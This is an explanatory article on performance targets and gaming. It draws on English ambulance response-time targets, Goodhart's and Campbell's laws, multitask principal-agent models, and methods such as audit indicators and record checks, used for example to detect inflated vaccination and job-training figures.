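# Does performance measurement improve outcomes despite gaming?

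## What counts as improvement, and what counts as gaming?

Performance measurement means judging people and organisations by numbers, such as waiting times for hospitals, test scores for schools or recorded crime for police forces. Governments and firms often also manage by these numbers. They set measurable targets in advance, monitor how close each unit comes to meeting them, and attach rewards or penalties to the results. Soviet planners ran state enterprises this way for some sixty years, and from 1998 the British government applied a much milder version to public services. Reported results usually improve under such schemes, but how much of the improvement is real has long been disputed.

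Ambulances in England show why the dispute is hard to settle. In the late 1990s the government told ambulance trusts, the National Health Service (NHS) bodies that ran the service, to reach 75% of "category A" calls (emergencies that may be immediately life-threatening) within 8 minutes by March 2001. Only three trusts hit the target that year, and London, the slowest, managed 42%. From 2002 the government made the target a key part of its published "star ratings", which ran from zero to three stars. A chief executive whose trust got zero stars could lose the job. By 2004–05, 26 of the 31 trusts were hitting the target. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) compares this with Wales, which had the same target but no star ratings and was still reaching fewer than 60% of category A calls within 8 minutes.

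Inspectors who checked the English records found that about a third of trusts had "corrected" response times by hand, so that calls that took just over 8 minutes were recorded as taking 8 minutes or less. The inspectors estimated that these corrections added at most 6% to a trust's figure, compared with gains of up to 20%, and Bevan and Hamblin conclude that the ratings did substantially improve performance against the target. They worry more about the definition of an emergency. Each trust decided which calls to put in category A, and the proportion varied fivefold between trusts.

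Price (2006), in *Treating the clock and not the patient*, interviewed 20 experienced paramedics, who thought the ambulance response-time target was easy to fiddle and sometimes bad for patients. The sample is small, and the interviews are evidence of what crews believed rather than of how often patients came to harm. A decade later, NHS England's medical director, Bruce Keogh, also criticised the target in a letter, *Ambulance Response Programme* (2017). The clock stopped when the first vehicle arrived, and he wrote that for a quarter of the patients who needed hospital treatment, that vehicle, often a motorbike, could not take them there. Keogh was arguing for a replacement scheme he had commissioned, but whether or not that scheme was better, the old clock did not measure how long these patients waited for transport.

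### The basic terms

The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about what the terms mean. The table defines the terms, with examples from a fictional town council's road-repair team.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Performance measure | A number by which someone judges how well a person or organisation is doing | The percentage of reported potholes that the team fills within 14 days |
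| Target | A level of the measure that someone has to reach | 90% by next March |
| Stakes | How much money, career or reputation depends on the measure | Below 90%, the manager loses a bonus |
| Genuine improvement | A change in the thing the measure is there to track | The team buys a second truck and mends roads sooner |
| Gaming | Making the measure look better without improving that thing | On day 13 the crew tips in loose gravel, which the next rain washes out |
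| Data manipulation | Gaming by altering, omitting or misclassifying records | A clerk enters a day-17 repair as day 14 |
| Effort substitution | Moving real effort from unmeasured work to measured work | The crew stops clearing drains, which nobody counts, and fills potholes |
| Distortion | Gaming and effort substitution together | The gravel, the false dates and the blocked drains |

People often confuse measures with targets, and the difference has political consequences. In a House of Commons debate in Hansard (2004), the MP Evan Harris wanted to keep performance indicators but drop targets, arguing that setting a fixed level causes the trouble. Tony Wright, whose committee had investigated the subject, replied that people who delivered the services had told it almost uniformly that targets gave them focus. The parties also disagreed about how many targets had been met. The government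 said it had met 85% of its 1998 targets, while the opposition said it had missed 38%. Wright's committee checked them all and found that either side could be right, depending on how one counted targets that were "partly met".

The term "gaming" is used even more loosely. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, include letting performance slip wherever no target applies. Kelman and Friedman (2009), in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, call that effort substitution and limit "gaming" to cases where the measured performance only appears better. The narrower usage is more helpful because, in effort substitution, the measured work really gets done, as when a road crew neglects its drains but fills the potholes.

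If a ministry is told only that a hospital has met its targets, it cannot distinguish between four situations that Bevan and Hood list. The hospital may be performing well overall. It may have done the measured work properly but let unmeasured work get worse. It may have met the letter of the target in a way that defeats its purpose. Or it may have missed the target and hidden the failure in the data. The third situation requires no false data. Britain once had a target for the number of farmland birds, and the head of the civil service remarked that the easiest way to meet it would be to breed birds in cages and release them. The count would then be accurate even though the countryside had not improved.

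### The common forms of gaming

The mildest form of gaming is to stop trying once a target has been met or missed. Ambulance staff complained that saving a patient after 8.01 minutes counted as a failure. A manager who cares only about the target has no reason to hurry once a call has passed the time limit, or to raise a trust that already meets the target from 76% to 85%. Results then cluster just within the target.

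When planners base each target on the previous year's output, a manager can also hold back results to keep next year's target low. Bevan and Hood quote a Soviet saying that a wise director fulfils the plan by 105 per cent, "but never 125 per cent". They add that the usual remedies conflict, because tailoring targets to each unit's past results discourages coasting at the threshold but rewards holding back, while a single target for everyone does the reverse. Strictly, neither tactic makes the current figure look better than the work behind it. Managers use them to secure a good assessment this year or next.

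Choosing easy cases makes performance look better than it is. If surgeons' death rates are public, a surgeon can lower their rate by declining the patients most likely to die, who may also be the ones with most to gain from an operation. About 2% of patients die in the heart operations at issue, so one extra death raises a surgeon's annual rate considerably. The incentive is clear, but the evidence that British surgeons turned away high-risk patients was anecdotal when Bevan and Hood wrote.

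The remaining forms of gaming falsify the records. Reclassifying moves a case into a category where it doesn't count against the organisation. A government audit in 2006 found that some ambulance organisations changed the urgency of a call after the job was over, so that a late arrival at an emergency was recorded as an acceptable arrival at something less serious. Inventing records is the crudest method. In Wiltshire, auditors found that control-room staff had replaced the response times of nearly 600 category A calls with made-up ones between April 2005 and July 2006. In the extreme case, the whole event is invented, as when a clinic bills for a patient who never came.

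### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Discussions of these problems often cite two maxims, usually in a stronger form than their originators gave them. The first began in monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks started using the money supply to guide policy, and each chose the measure of cash and deposits whose past relationship with national income looked most stable. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen. In *Goodhart's law* (reposted in 2018), the economist Charles Goodhart recalls telling a 1975 conference in Sydney that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when the authorities put pressure on it "for control purposes". He meant it as a "humorous, throwaway line", and he says it rested on limited observation, without deeper analysis. The better-known version, "When a measure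 becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing about university audits in *Improving ratings* (1997).

The American psychologist Donald Campbell arrived at the second maxim at about the same time, from studying public programmes. He wrote that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more likely it is "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". His police example shows both effects. Some American forces were under pressure to raise their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes solved, and a burglar could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, possibly including some that other people had committed. This made the clearance rate misleading and distorted sentencing. Campbell took his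 evidence seriously but described it as predominantly anecdotal.

Goodhart's and Campbell's laws both allow for a measured system to improve. Goodhart's concerns a relationship between two quantities, which can weaken while both quantities get better. The ambulance target relied on a relationship between response time and survival. In Scottish data, 6% of cardiac arrest patients whom crews reached within 14 minutes survived to leave hospital, and researchers estimated that the figure would have been between 8% and 10% if crews had arrived within 8 or 5 minutes. The English health department later said that its target could save as many as 1,800 lives a year. Goodhart's law is a reason to doubt that number, because a motorbike that arrives in time to meet the target may help a patient less than the fast responses in the older data did, but it is no reason to think that the target saved no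 lives. Under Campbell's law, corruption grows as a measure is used more, but the law leaves open whether the corruption outweighs the good. Even Strathern's version, the bluntest of the three, is about the quality of the measure, which can become a poor guide to a service that is improving.

### Real share and net benefit

A reported gain can be part real and part gaming. The *real share* is the fraction of the gain that is genuine improvement. Suppose a hospital reports that the number of patients per thousand who wait longer than some limit has fallen from 100 to 40. Outside auditors check the original records and find that the current number is 55.

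Reported gain = 100 − 40 = 60

True gain = 100 − 55 = 45

Real share = 45 ÷ 60 = 75%

Most of the reported gain happened. The other 15 cases are still over the limit, and somebody has made them disappear from the figures.

The calculation assumes that the starting figure was accurate, so a recount needs to check that figure as well as the final one. If staff were already hiding 10 cases before the target came in, the true fall was from 110 to 55, and the real share is 92%. If they had padded the first count by 10 to make later progress look better, the true fall was from 90 to 55, and the real share is 58%. Campbell had heard rumours of this kind of manipulation in American remedial education, where a lower score on the first test would produce a larger gain.

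The share of a gain that counts as real also depends on what the auditors recount. In the ambulance figures, the largest gain was 20 points and the largest correction was 6. If one trust had both, 14 of its 20 points, or 70% of the gain, would be real. With the same correction and a gain of only 8 points, the real share would be 25%. But both calculations rely on the official response times. If what matters is when a vehicle that can carry the patient arrives, an honest recount of the official times would miss the problem, and the real share would be lower by an amount that nobody has calculated.

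*Net benefit* is the genuine improvement minus the harm that distortion does elsewhere. In the hospital example, if each long wait avoided counts as one unit of good, the genuine improvement is 45 units per thousand patients. Suppose that staff found the time by cancelling follow-up appointments, which no target covers, and that this harmed 20 other patients per thousand. Suppose also that each harm is three times as bad as a long wait, which is a value judgement that recounting cannot settle. The loss is then 60 units and the net benefit is 45 − 60 = −15, although the real share is still 75%. Had the auditors confirmed the hospital's figure of 40, all 60 units of the reported gain would have been genuine, so the real share would have been 100% and the net benefit zero. Conversely, a reported gain of 60 that contains only 10 genuine cases, with no harm elsewhere, has a real share of 17% and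 a net benefit of +10.

Public Finance's *NAO will need more funds to audit targets* (2003) reported that managers at Bristol Eye Hospital, trying to meet a waiting-time target for first consultations, cancelled follow-up appointments for existing patients, and that 25 people lost some or all of their sight. A recount of first appointments could have found nothing wrong, because new patients were getting them. Bevan and Hood think 25 is probably an underestimate, but Wright complained in Hansard that one tabloid had inflated the number to thousands.

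The harm from the ambulance target is easier to describe than to add up. By 2017, half of all calls had no national response target, and Keogh reported in his letter that response times for those patients had doubled in some trusts within two years. NHS England's *New ambulance service standards announced* (2017) reported that controllers sometimes sent three or four vehicles to one call to be sure of meeting the target time, and that one in four was stood down before it arrived. Other patients lived because a crew reached them sooner, but nobody knows how many. As late as 2011, the National Audit Office's *Transforming NHS ambulance services* found that a lack of data on patient outcomes was holding the trusts back.

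## Why does rewarding a measure produce both real work and gaming?

In 2002 an ambulance trust could improve its response figure by stationing crews closer to likely emergencies or by having someone edit the times. Either method also raised its chance of a good star rating. Economists study this kind of choice with principal-agent models, in which one party (the principal) pays another (the agent) for work that the principal cannot fully see. The early models left no room for gaming because they gave the agent a single task and assumed that the principal could measure and reward everything that mattered. The only drawback of a strong reward in these models was that bad luck could cut the agent's pay. In *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, Gibbons (2001) admits that this classic theory cannot even express the idea in the title of Steven Kerr's well-known 1975 article, "On the Folly of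 Rewarding A, While Hoping for B".

### Several tasks, only some of them measured

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom gave the agent more than one task. Their main example is a teacher who can spend time on basic skills, which standardised tests measure, or on curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, which the tests largely miss. A bonus for test scores makes the teacher work harder, but it also makes every hour of untested teaching more expensive, because the teacher could have spent that hour earning the bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, derive the reward that best balances the two effects. If the test is perfectly accurate, their formula comes down to this:

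Best reward = value of an extra hour on tested skills − value of the untested teaching that it displaces

Suppose that an extra hour of drilling is worth 10 and displaces half an hour of discussion. If discussion is worth 12 an hour, the drilling displaces 6 worth of discussion, so the best reward is 10 − 6 = 4. If discussion is worth 20 an hour, the best reward is zero, and above that the school would do better to penalise high scores. If teaching basic skills makes the rest easier to teach, nothing is displaced and the best reward goes up. The best reward is lower when the test is noisy or the teacher dislikes risk.

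Holmstrom and Milgrom model a builder renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the job finishes on time but not whether the builder is courteous, careful or helpful. The builder likes working up to a certain number of hours and doesn't mind how those hours are divided, so on a fixed fee the builder will divide them as the owner asks. If the owner adds even a small bonus for speed, any hour spent on care costs the builder money, and the builder puts all the hours into speed. If a careless job is worthless, the owner pays the bonus and gets nothing of value, so the best contract is a fixed fee, even if the builder is indifferent to risk.

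This conclusion depends on strong assumptions. Real builders don't drop all care for a small bonus, and few jobs become worthless when done without care. It also assumes the builder will do a decent amount of work without a bonus, since a fixed fee would get nothing from someone who works only for bonuses. The teacher formula needs weaker assumptions and supports the more moderate conclusion that a reward should be weaker when the unmeasured work it displaces is more valuable.

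Holmstrom and Milgrom's evidence comes from the contracts that firms choose. A burger franchise holder pays the chain at most 10% of sales and keeps the rest, while the manager of a nearly identical restaurant owned by the chain typically gets no explicit bonus on sales or profit. The franchise holder also gains if the business becomes more valuable, and so has a reason to look after it that a manager on a sales bonus would lack. Makers of electronic components tended to employ their own sales staff, rather than use independent agents on commission, where they found it hard to measure each person's sales. These patterns fit the theory, but they don't show what managers would have neglected under a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom themselves mention a rival explanation for leaving deadlines out of house renovation contracts, which is that owners change the design so often that a deadline would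 soon be void.

Their theory also suggests that an employer can keep strong rewards by putting the easily measured tasks into one job and the others into another, then paying a large bonus only in the first. A school could have one teacher for basic skills and another for essays and discussion. A hospital can hardly separate speed from care in this way, because the same nurse provides both to the same patient.

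### Alignment and noise

The *alignment* of a measure is how closely the actions that raise it match the actions that raise true value. Gerald Feltham and Jim Xie worked out the basic mathematics in *Performance Measure Congruity and Diversity in Multi-Task Principal/Agent Relations* (1994). George Baker had reached a related result in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992), for situations where the agent knows things about each case that the principal doesn't. He concluded that rewards should be weaker when the agent can put effort into the wrong cases. The department store Sears had this problem in its car-repair shops. It paid mechanics according to the profit on the repairs that customers authorised, so a mechanic could earn as much from a needless repair as from a necessary one. Mechanics misled customers into paying for needless repairs, and Sears dropped the scheme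 in 1992.

The mathematics of alignment is easiest to see with the fictional road-repair team. Let x be its work on potholes and y its work on drains, and suppose that the council values the two equally:

True value = x + y

Measure = x (the council counts only potholes)

We can draw each formula as an arrow on a graph with potholes on the horizontal axis and drains on the vertical. The arrow for true value goes one step across and one step up, and the arrow for the measure goes one step across, so the angle between them is 45 degrees. If the council instead counted the forms the team files, and filing them helped neither potholes nor drains, the angle would be 90 degrees and rewarding the count would produce no useful work. If it used a residents' survey whose score rises with both kinds of work, but three times as much for potholes, the formula would be 3x + y and the angle about 27 degrees.

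The size of the angle determines how much a reward can achieve. The surplus is the value of the work minus the cost of doing it. If the tasks are equally hard and don't interfere with each other, the best bonus on a measure produces a share of the ideal surplus equal to the squared cosine of the angle. That is 50% for the pothole count, 80% for the survey and zero for the forms. Gibbons and Kaplan point out in *Formal Measures in Informal Management* that an organisation can therefore gain by paying for a measure with a smaller angle, or by using a second measure alongside the first. The council should be willing to pay up to 30% of the ideal surplus to replace the count with the survey.

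The length of the measure's arrow matters much less than its angle, because the council can correct for length, but not for a bad angle, by changing the bonus rate. If the council counted square centimetres of repaired road instead of potholes, the numbers would be far bigger, but with a far smaller bonus per unit the team would behave in the same way.

Noise is a different fault. It is the part of a measure that the agent cannot control, such as a hard frost that opens forty potholes in a week. It turns pay into a gamble, and a worker who dislikes risk will want compensation for that. Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, separates the two faults in one equation:

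Surplus achieved = ideal surplus × alignment factor × noise factor

The alignment factor is the squared cosine. The noise factor is 1 if the measure is perfectly precise or the worker doesn't mind risk, and it falls towards zero as noise and the worker's dislike of risk increase. If both factors are 50%, the council gets a quarter of the ideal surplus. The council could remove most of the noise by averaging the pothole count over several years, which would bring it close to half the ideal surplus. Averaging could not take it past half, because the count would still leave out the drains.

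People often look for a measure that has moved closely with what they care about. Gibbons, following Baker, explains why this can mislead them. A company's yearly earnings and share price may rise and fall together because booms and recessions affect both. But managers can raise this year's earnings by neglecting the long term, which the share price also reflects, so a bonus on earnings can damage the firm despite the close correlation. This is one way Goodhart's law can hold. The correlation came from events outside anyone's control, and the reward gives people a reason to act on the measure directly.

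The angle is a less reliable guide when some tasks are harder than others, or when doing one makes another easier or harder. Schnedler (2006), in *Task Difficulty, Performance Measure Characteristics, and the Trade-Off*, proves that a perfectly aligned measure is sure to beat an equally precise misaligned one only if all tasks are equally difficult and independent. Budde gives a counterexample in which only one task has value but a second task makes it easier. A measure that counts both tasks is misaligned, yet the principal does better with it than with a perfectly aligned measure that has the same signal-to-noise ratio, if the worker dislikes risk enough. For Budde, what matters is how close the work people end up doing is to the work that would be best, and a measure's resemblance to the goal is only a rough guide to that.

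### A simple model of real work and gaming

In this framework, gaming is a task that raises the measure but has no value. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe in a footnote that if agents can waste resources on manipulating a measure, the principal should set the reward to balance that waste against the real work. The model below illustrates this balance with invented numbers.

An agent chooses an amount of real work, e, and an amount of gaming, g. Both raise the measure by the same amount, so the reported gain is e + g. The agent maximises

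s(e + g) − e²/2a − g²/2b − dg

Here s is the stakes, the reward per unit of reported gain. The next two terms are the effort that real work and gaming take, which rises faster and faster because people use the easy methods first. A larger a makes real work easier, and a larger b makes gaming easier. The last term is the expected punishment, where d is the chance of being caught multiplied by the penalty, per unit of gaming. Real work also has a ceiling, E, because an ambulance can go only so fast and a trust has only so many ambulances.

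The agent keeps adding real work until the next unit would cost as much as it earns. That unit costs e/a and earns s, so the agent stops at e = sa, or at the ceiling if that comes first. The next unit of gaming costs g/b plus the expected punishment d, so the agent stops at g = b(s − d), and doesn't game at all if the punishment is larger than the reward. In short:

e = min(sa, E)

g = max(0, b(s − d))

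Without a ceiling or a penalty, the agent does sa of real work and sb of gaming. The real share of the gain is sa/(sa + sb) = a/(a + b), which doesn't depend on the stakes, s. If real work and gaming are equally easy, half the gain is real whatever the size of the bonus. If real work is three times as easy as gaming, three quarters of the gain is real.

The stakes still matter, because gaming uses up effort. Suppose a = b = 1 and each unit of real work is worth 10. At stakes of 5, the agent does 5 units of real work and 5 of gaming, which produces a value of 50 and uses effort valued at 25. At stakes of 10, the agent does 10 units of each, which produces a value of 100 but uses effort valued at 100. The real share is 50% in both cases, but the stronger reward leaves no net benefit.

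With a ceiling and a penalty, the share of real work depends on the stakes. In the table, a and b are still 1 and the ceiling is 3.

| Stakes (s) | Expected penalty (d) | Real work (e) | Gaming (g) | Reported gain | Real share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 100% |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 60% |
| 8 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 33% |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 100% |
| 8 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 43% |

With the penalty at 2, raising the stakes from 4 to 8 lifts the reported gain from 5 to 9. All of the increase is gaming, but anyone who saw only the reported figures would think the stronger reward had worked. Doubling the penalty to 4 stops the gaming at stakes of 4, but at stakes of 8 the real share of the reported gain rises only to 43%. The higher penalty also cuts the reported gain at stakes of 4 from 5 to 3, although the agent does as much real work as before, so a minister who tightens the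 audit should expect reported results to look worse.

Most of the damage at high stakes comes from the ceiling, which pushes the real share towards zero as the stakes rise. Without it, and with the penalty still at 2, the real share would be 57% at stakes of 8 and would never drop below 50%, however high the stakes went. In the model, results are therefore worst where people have run out of honest ways to improve and the pressure keeps rising. A more capable agent who has already reached the ceiling can only get better at gaming. Field evidence is needed to show whether real organisations respond to higher stakes in this way.

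Raising the stakes can be worthwhile even if a smaller share of the reported gain is real. Suppose that each unit of gaming does half a unit of harm to somebody else. With the penalty at 2, the net benefit is highest at stakes of 3, where the agent just reaches the ceiling on real work and does only one unit of gaming. The net benefit is then 2.5, although a quarter of the reported gain is false. At stakes of 2 the net benefit is 2. It is also 2 at stakes of 4, because the extra unit of real work offsets the harm from gaming. At stakes of 8 it is zero.

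The model rewards every unit of gain, whereas a target rewards only reaching a level, so it also leads to the coasting and bunching that ambulance crews described. The model also leaves out unmeasured work that people might neglect, so it covers gaming but not effort substitution.

### Motivation, learning and honesty

The agent in this model, unlike real people, does nothing without a reward, learns nothing, and feels neither guilt nor pleasure about cheating.

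Guilt works like an extra penalty. Suppose two managers face stakes of 4 and an expected penalty of 2, but one hates cheating so much that guilt doubles the penalty. That manager reports a gain of 3, all of it real. The other also achieves a real gain of 3 but reports 5. An employer who promotes people on reported results will choose the one who cheats. Somebody who enjoys beating the system would exaggerate even more, because the penalty is in effect smaller for them.

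In a theoretical model by the economist Michael Gibbs, incentive pay shifts effort from learning towards immediate output. Faster learning usually makes a measure less distorted and harder to manipulate, but where a job consists mainly of a few key tasks, an employee who learns quickly may become better at manipulating the measure.

The most disputed question is whether rewards weaken the motivation people already have. Many nurses and teachers would work hard without a bonus, and some psychologists and economists argue that rewards "crowd out" this motivation, so that people who used to do a job for its own sake start doing it for the money. In the model, crowding out would mean that agents do some real work without a reward and that the reward removes some of this work. Suppose an agent does 2 units of work out of interest and loses that interest as soon as anyone offers a bonus. Stakes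 of 1 would then cut real work from 2 to 1, while stakes of 3 would raise it to 3.

Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found roughly this pattern in *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), when they gave Israeli students a 50-question IQ test. Students with no bonus answered about 28 questions correctly, those paid a tenth of a shekel per correct answer got about 23 right, and those paid one or three shekels got over 34. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), they studied day-care centres in Haifa that began to fine parents for collecting their children late. More parents came late, and this continued after the centres dropped the fine. Gneezy and Rustichini argued that parents had started to treat lateness as a service they could buy.

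The broadest evidence comes from *A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation* (1999), in which Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan pooled 128 experiments. People promised a tangible reward for an interesting task generally spent less time on it afterwards, when they were free to choose what to do, while people who were praised tended to spend more. The review found no loss of interest when the rewarded task was dull.

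These findings are a weaker argument against performance targets than they may seem. The pooled experiments mostly test what people do after the reward has gone, but a hospital target usually stays in force. The IQ test suggests that a large enough reward can more than replace the motivation it destroys, at least for an hour. In some jobs, rewards have also brought large gains with no obvious crowding out. Gibbons cites Edward Lazear's study of a car windscreen fitting firm, where output rose after the firm switched from salaries to pay per windscreen, partly because existing staff worked harder and partly because different people wanted to work there. But that job is narrow and easy to check, and Gibbons regards it as an exception.

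Who takes the job may matter as much as how the reward affects them. Chaigneau (2026) shows in a theoretical model that firms do best to hire managers who care especially about work that is hard to measure. The firm can then attach strong rewards to the rest, because the managers' own preferences keep them from neglecting the hard-to-measure work. If strong rewards weakened those preferences, the firm could rely on them less. The crowding-out experiments cannot show how likely that is in a hospital or a school, where people stay for years. The experiments also measured effort and interest rather than gaming.

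## How can genuine gains be told apart from gaming?

The real share of a gain is easy to calculate once the true figure is known. In the hospital example, auditors found that figure by recounting the long waits. Often nobody can do this, because the original records are missing or false, or are accurate but cover the wrong thing. Researchers then have to infer how much gaming took place, and each method detects only some kinds of gaming.

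### Comparing the measure with an audit indicator

An audit indicator is a second measure of the same thing that carries no reward. If the work has really improved, both measures should rise. If people have only pushed up the number they are paid for, the audit indicator should stay where it was. The difference between the two gains is an estimate of the false part:

Inflation = gain on the rewarded measure − gain on the audit indicator

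The reported gain and the independently measured gain have to be on a common scale, such as percentage points. Suppose a council's road-repair team reports that the share of potholes it fills within 14 days has risen from 60% to 80%. An inspector who follows a random sample of potholes, and whose findings affect nobody's pay, finds a rise from 60% to 70%. The reported gain is inflated by 20 − 10 = 10 points, so 50% of it is real. If the inspector used a stricter definition of "filled" that lowered the inspection figures by 5 points in both years, the result would be the same, because a constant difference cancels out. Researchers have used low-stakes school tests and satellite readings of pollution in the same way.

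However, the two measures may cover different content. If the inspector samples only side streets and the team has improved mostly on main roads, the audit will understate the gain and make an honest team look dishonest. A team that neglects unmeasured work could just as easily look honest. Neither measure covers drains, so the two could agree perfectly even if all the town's drains were blocked.

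Audits can also be noisy. If the inspector follows 100 potholes a year, chance could move the audit gain by about 13 points either way, so an inflation estimate of 10 points could be due to chance. With 1,000 potholes a year, the margin shrinks to about 4 points, and the council can be fairly sure that the reported gain is inflated.

Finally, an audit indicator stops being an independent check once the people being measured know about it and have a reason to care about the result. A team that learns which streets the inspector visits can repair those first. The audit gain then rises, so the estimated inflation falls even though the team is gaming more.

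### Childhood vaccination

The best-known use of this method concerns the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, which children need in three doses. GAVI, an alliance that funds vaccination in poor countries, was offering governments $20 for each additional child they reported as immunised. *Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation and the impact of global initiatives* (Lim and colleagues, 2008) compared those reports with household surveys, in which interviewers ask families about their own children and families have nothing to gain by overstating the answer.

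Lim and colleagues estimated survey-based coverage in 193 countries from 1986 to 2006. For each country and year they subtracted it from official coverage, and then tested whether the gap was larger when GAVI was paying. They allowed for lasting differences between countries and for changes that affected all countries at once. The payments significantly widened the gap. In the 51 countries that received them, governments reported 13.9 million additional immunised children, while the surveys pointed to 7.4 million:

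Inflation = 13.9 million − 7.4 million = 6.5 million children

Real share = 7.4 ÷ 13.9 = 53%

The uncertainty range for the survey figure is 5.7 to 9.2 million, so the real share could be between 41% and 66%. GAVI paid $290 million but would have owed about $150 million based on the survey figures.

Six countries overstated their increase in childhood immunization coverage about fourfold, ten overstated it more than twofold, and 23 overstated it by less than that, according to UW News' *Global childhood immunization coverage growing at only half the officially reported rate* (2008), a release from the researchers' university. Eight understated their increase. In Niger and Mali, official coverage was almost 100%, but it was closer to 50% in the surveys.

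Much of the gap between official and surveyed coverage existed before the payments. In 1999, the year GAVI launched, worldwide coverage was 81% according to official figures and 69% according to surveys. By 2006 the figures were 90% and 74%, so the gap had grown from 12 points to 16. Attributing the whole 2006 gap to the payments would overstate their effect, which is why the formula compares gains and why Lim and colleagues looked at how each country's gap changed.

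Fraud is only one possible reason for the change. Stephen Lim told UW News that the researchers did not know exactly what caused the gap, and suggested poor record-keeping in health centres or pressure on staff to meet their supervisors' targets. A clinic that starts recording doses it used to leave out will also report a gain without vaccinating anyone new. Surveys contain errors too, because parents lose vaccination cards and misremember doses. Statistics Norway later did a separate study of why administrative and survey figures for vaccination disagree. But ordinary errors in administrative records or surveys would not explain why the gap widened when the funding arrived.

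The payments did not necessarily produce the 7.4 million real immunisations either. Survey-based coverage had already risen from 65% to 70% between 1990 and 2000, and it rose only slightly faster in the next six years, by another 4 points. An audit indicator can show that a gain happened, but a comparison with places that had no reward is needed to tell whether the reward caused it.

*The Political Economy of Bad Data* (Sandefur and Glassman, 2015) used administrative and survey data from African countries and also found that governments overstated vaccination to the donors who were paying for it. The Center for Global Development, which published an early version of the paper, puts the overestimate of coverage at 5 percent across 41 countries. This is not necessarily milder than the earlier result, because it describes the level of coverage, and a small error in a level can be a large part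 of a gain. If true coverage rises from 55% to 60% and a government reports 63%, it has overstated the level by 5 percent, but three of the eight points it claims to have gained are false.

Sandefur and Glassman also found a case in which the government was misled. After several African countries replaced school fees with a grant for each enrolled pupil, official enrolment figures diverged from what households reported. Schools could now bring in money by inventing pupils, which they could not do when they relied on fees. The ministry compiled the official statistics from the schools' false reports, so an audit of its arithmetic would not have found the problem.

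Christopher Murray, another of the vaccination researchers, wanted donors to make independent measurement a condition of funding. That would give governments a reason to influence the surveys. But a survey of randomly chosen homes is much harder to influence than a clinic's register, so the change would probably still be an improvement.

### Clustering, decoys and record checks

When a target has a sharp limit, researchers sometimes don't need a second measure. They count the cases in narrow bands on either side of the limit and use the bands further away to estimate how many to expect in each. Suppose they expect about 95 ambulance calls in each ten-second band around the 8-minute limit. If the last band inside the limit holds 140 calls and the first band outside holds 50, about 45 calls seem to have moved from just outside the limit to just inside it. Analysts have found a similar pile-up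 at the four-hour limit in English emergency departments.

The pile-up shows that people responded to the limit but not how they did it. A crew may have driven faster at the end, or somebody may have edited the time. Pascal Courty and Gerald Marschke's chapter in *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues, 2011) describes research on American economics students whose marks clustered just above the grade boundaries. Those students had adjusted how hard they worked, and the marks were real. The method also misses gaming away from the limit, and a careful cheat can avoid detection by spreading out the false times.

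Decoys come closer to showing what people actually do. An investigator poses as a customer with a problem whose right answer is already known. For example, the investigator might take a car with one worn part to a mechanic and see how many repairs the mechanic recommends. Some police departments test their own officers this way. But each test is expensive, so samples are usually small. If 30 decoys in a row receive honest treatment, the true rate of cheating could still be nearly 10%. Many services cannot use decoys because investigators cannot fake the problems they treat, such as cardiac arrest.

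Re-examining records means tracing a reported figure back to the original logs. This can identify who gamed the figure and by how much, as when inspectors estimated how much "corrected" ambulance times had added to reported performance. It fails if the original entry was false, or if every entry is true but the gaming consisted of choosing what to report.

Courty and Marschke found a case of true but selective reporting in a large American job-training programme. Under the Job Training Partnership Act of 1982, more than 620 local centres trained poor and unemployed people, and centres that beat their performance standards received somewhat larger budgets. The most important measure was the share of trainees who had a job on the day the centre closed their file. Courty and Marschke (2003) explain in *Making Government Accountable* that centres in an earlier programme had kept some people's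 files open for two or three years after last seeing them. The Department of Labor therefore required centres to close a file within 90 days of the last training session.

Centres tended to close a trainee's file at once if the trainee had a job, and otherwise to wait until the trainee found one or the 90 days ran out. The reports could be accurate, so a check for false entries would not have caught this. But the records also showed when training had ended, so Courty and Marschke could recalculate the employment rate for that day. It was 47.0%, and the centres' choice of dates had raised the reported rate to 58.3%.

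Some of that difference may not be gaming, since a job that starts on day 60 is a real job and the department had wanted to give centres time to find one. Centres' behaviour at the end of the financial year is clearer evidence. Suppose a centre has closed 200 files, 130 of them for people in work, which is 65% against a standard of 64%. It also has 20 open files for trainees who have finished and are unemployed. It can close three of those and still pass, at 130 ÷ 203 = 64.04%, but a fourth would take it below 64%, so its best plan is to hold the other 17 until next year. A centre that is far above the standard, or has no hope of reaching it, would do best to close all 20 now so that they don't count against it next year. Courty and Marschke found that real centres behaved much like this, and it is hard to see how a trainee's needs could depend on whether the centre was close to its standard.

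They also found that the centres that timed their reports most actively produced the smallest earnings gains per trainee. They take this as a sign that timing reports took up staff hours. That may be right, but a badly run centre could easily both train people poorly and have more need to time its reports.

### Checking whether later outcomes follow

If a gain is genuine, the benefits that the measure stands for should eventually appear. For job training, the benefit is higher earnings than trainees would have had without it. To estimate this, researchers at 16 centres randomly chose which accepted applicants could have training and barred the rest from it for 18 months. Both groups then reported their earnings and employment in follow-up surveys.

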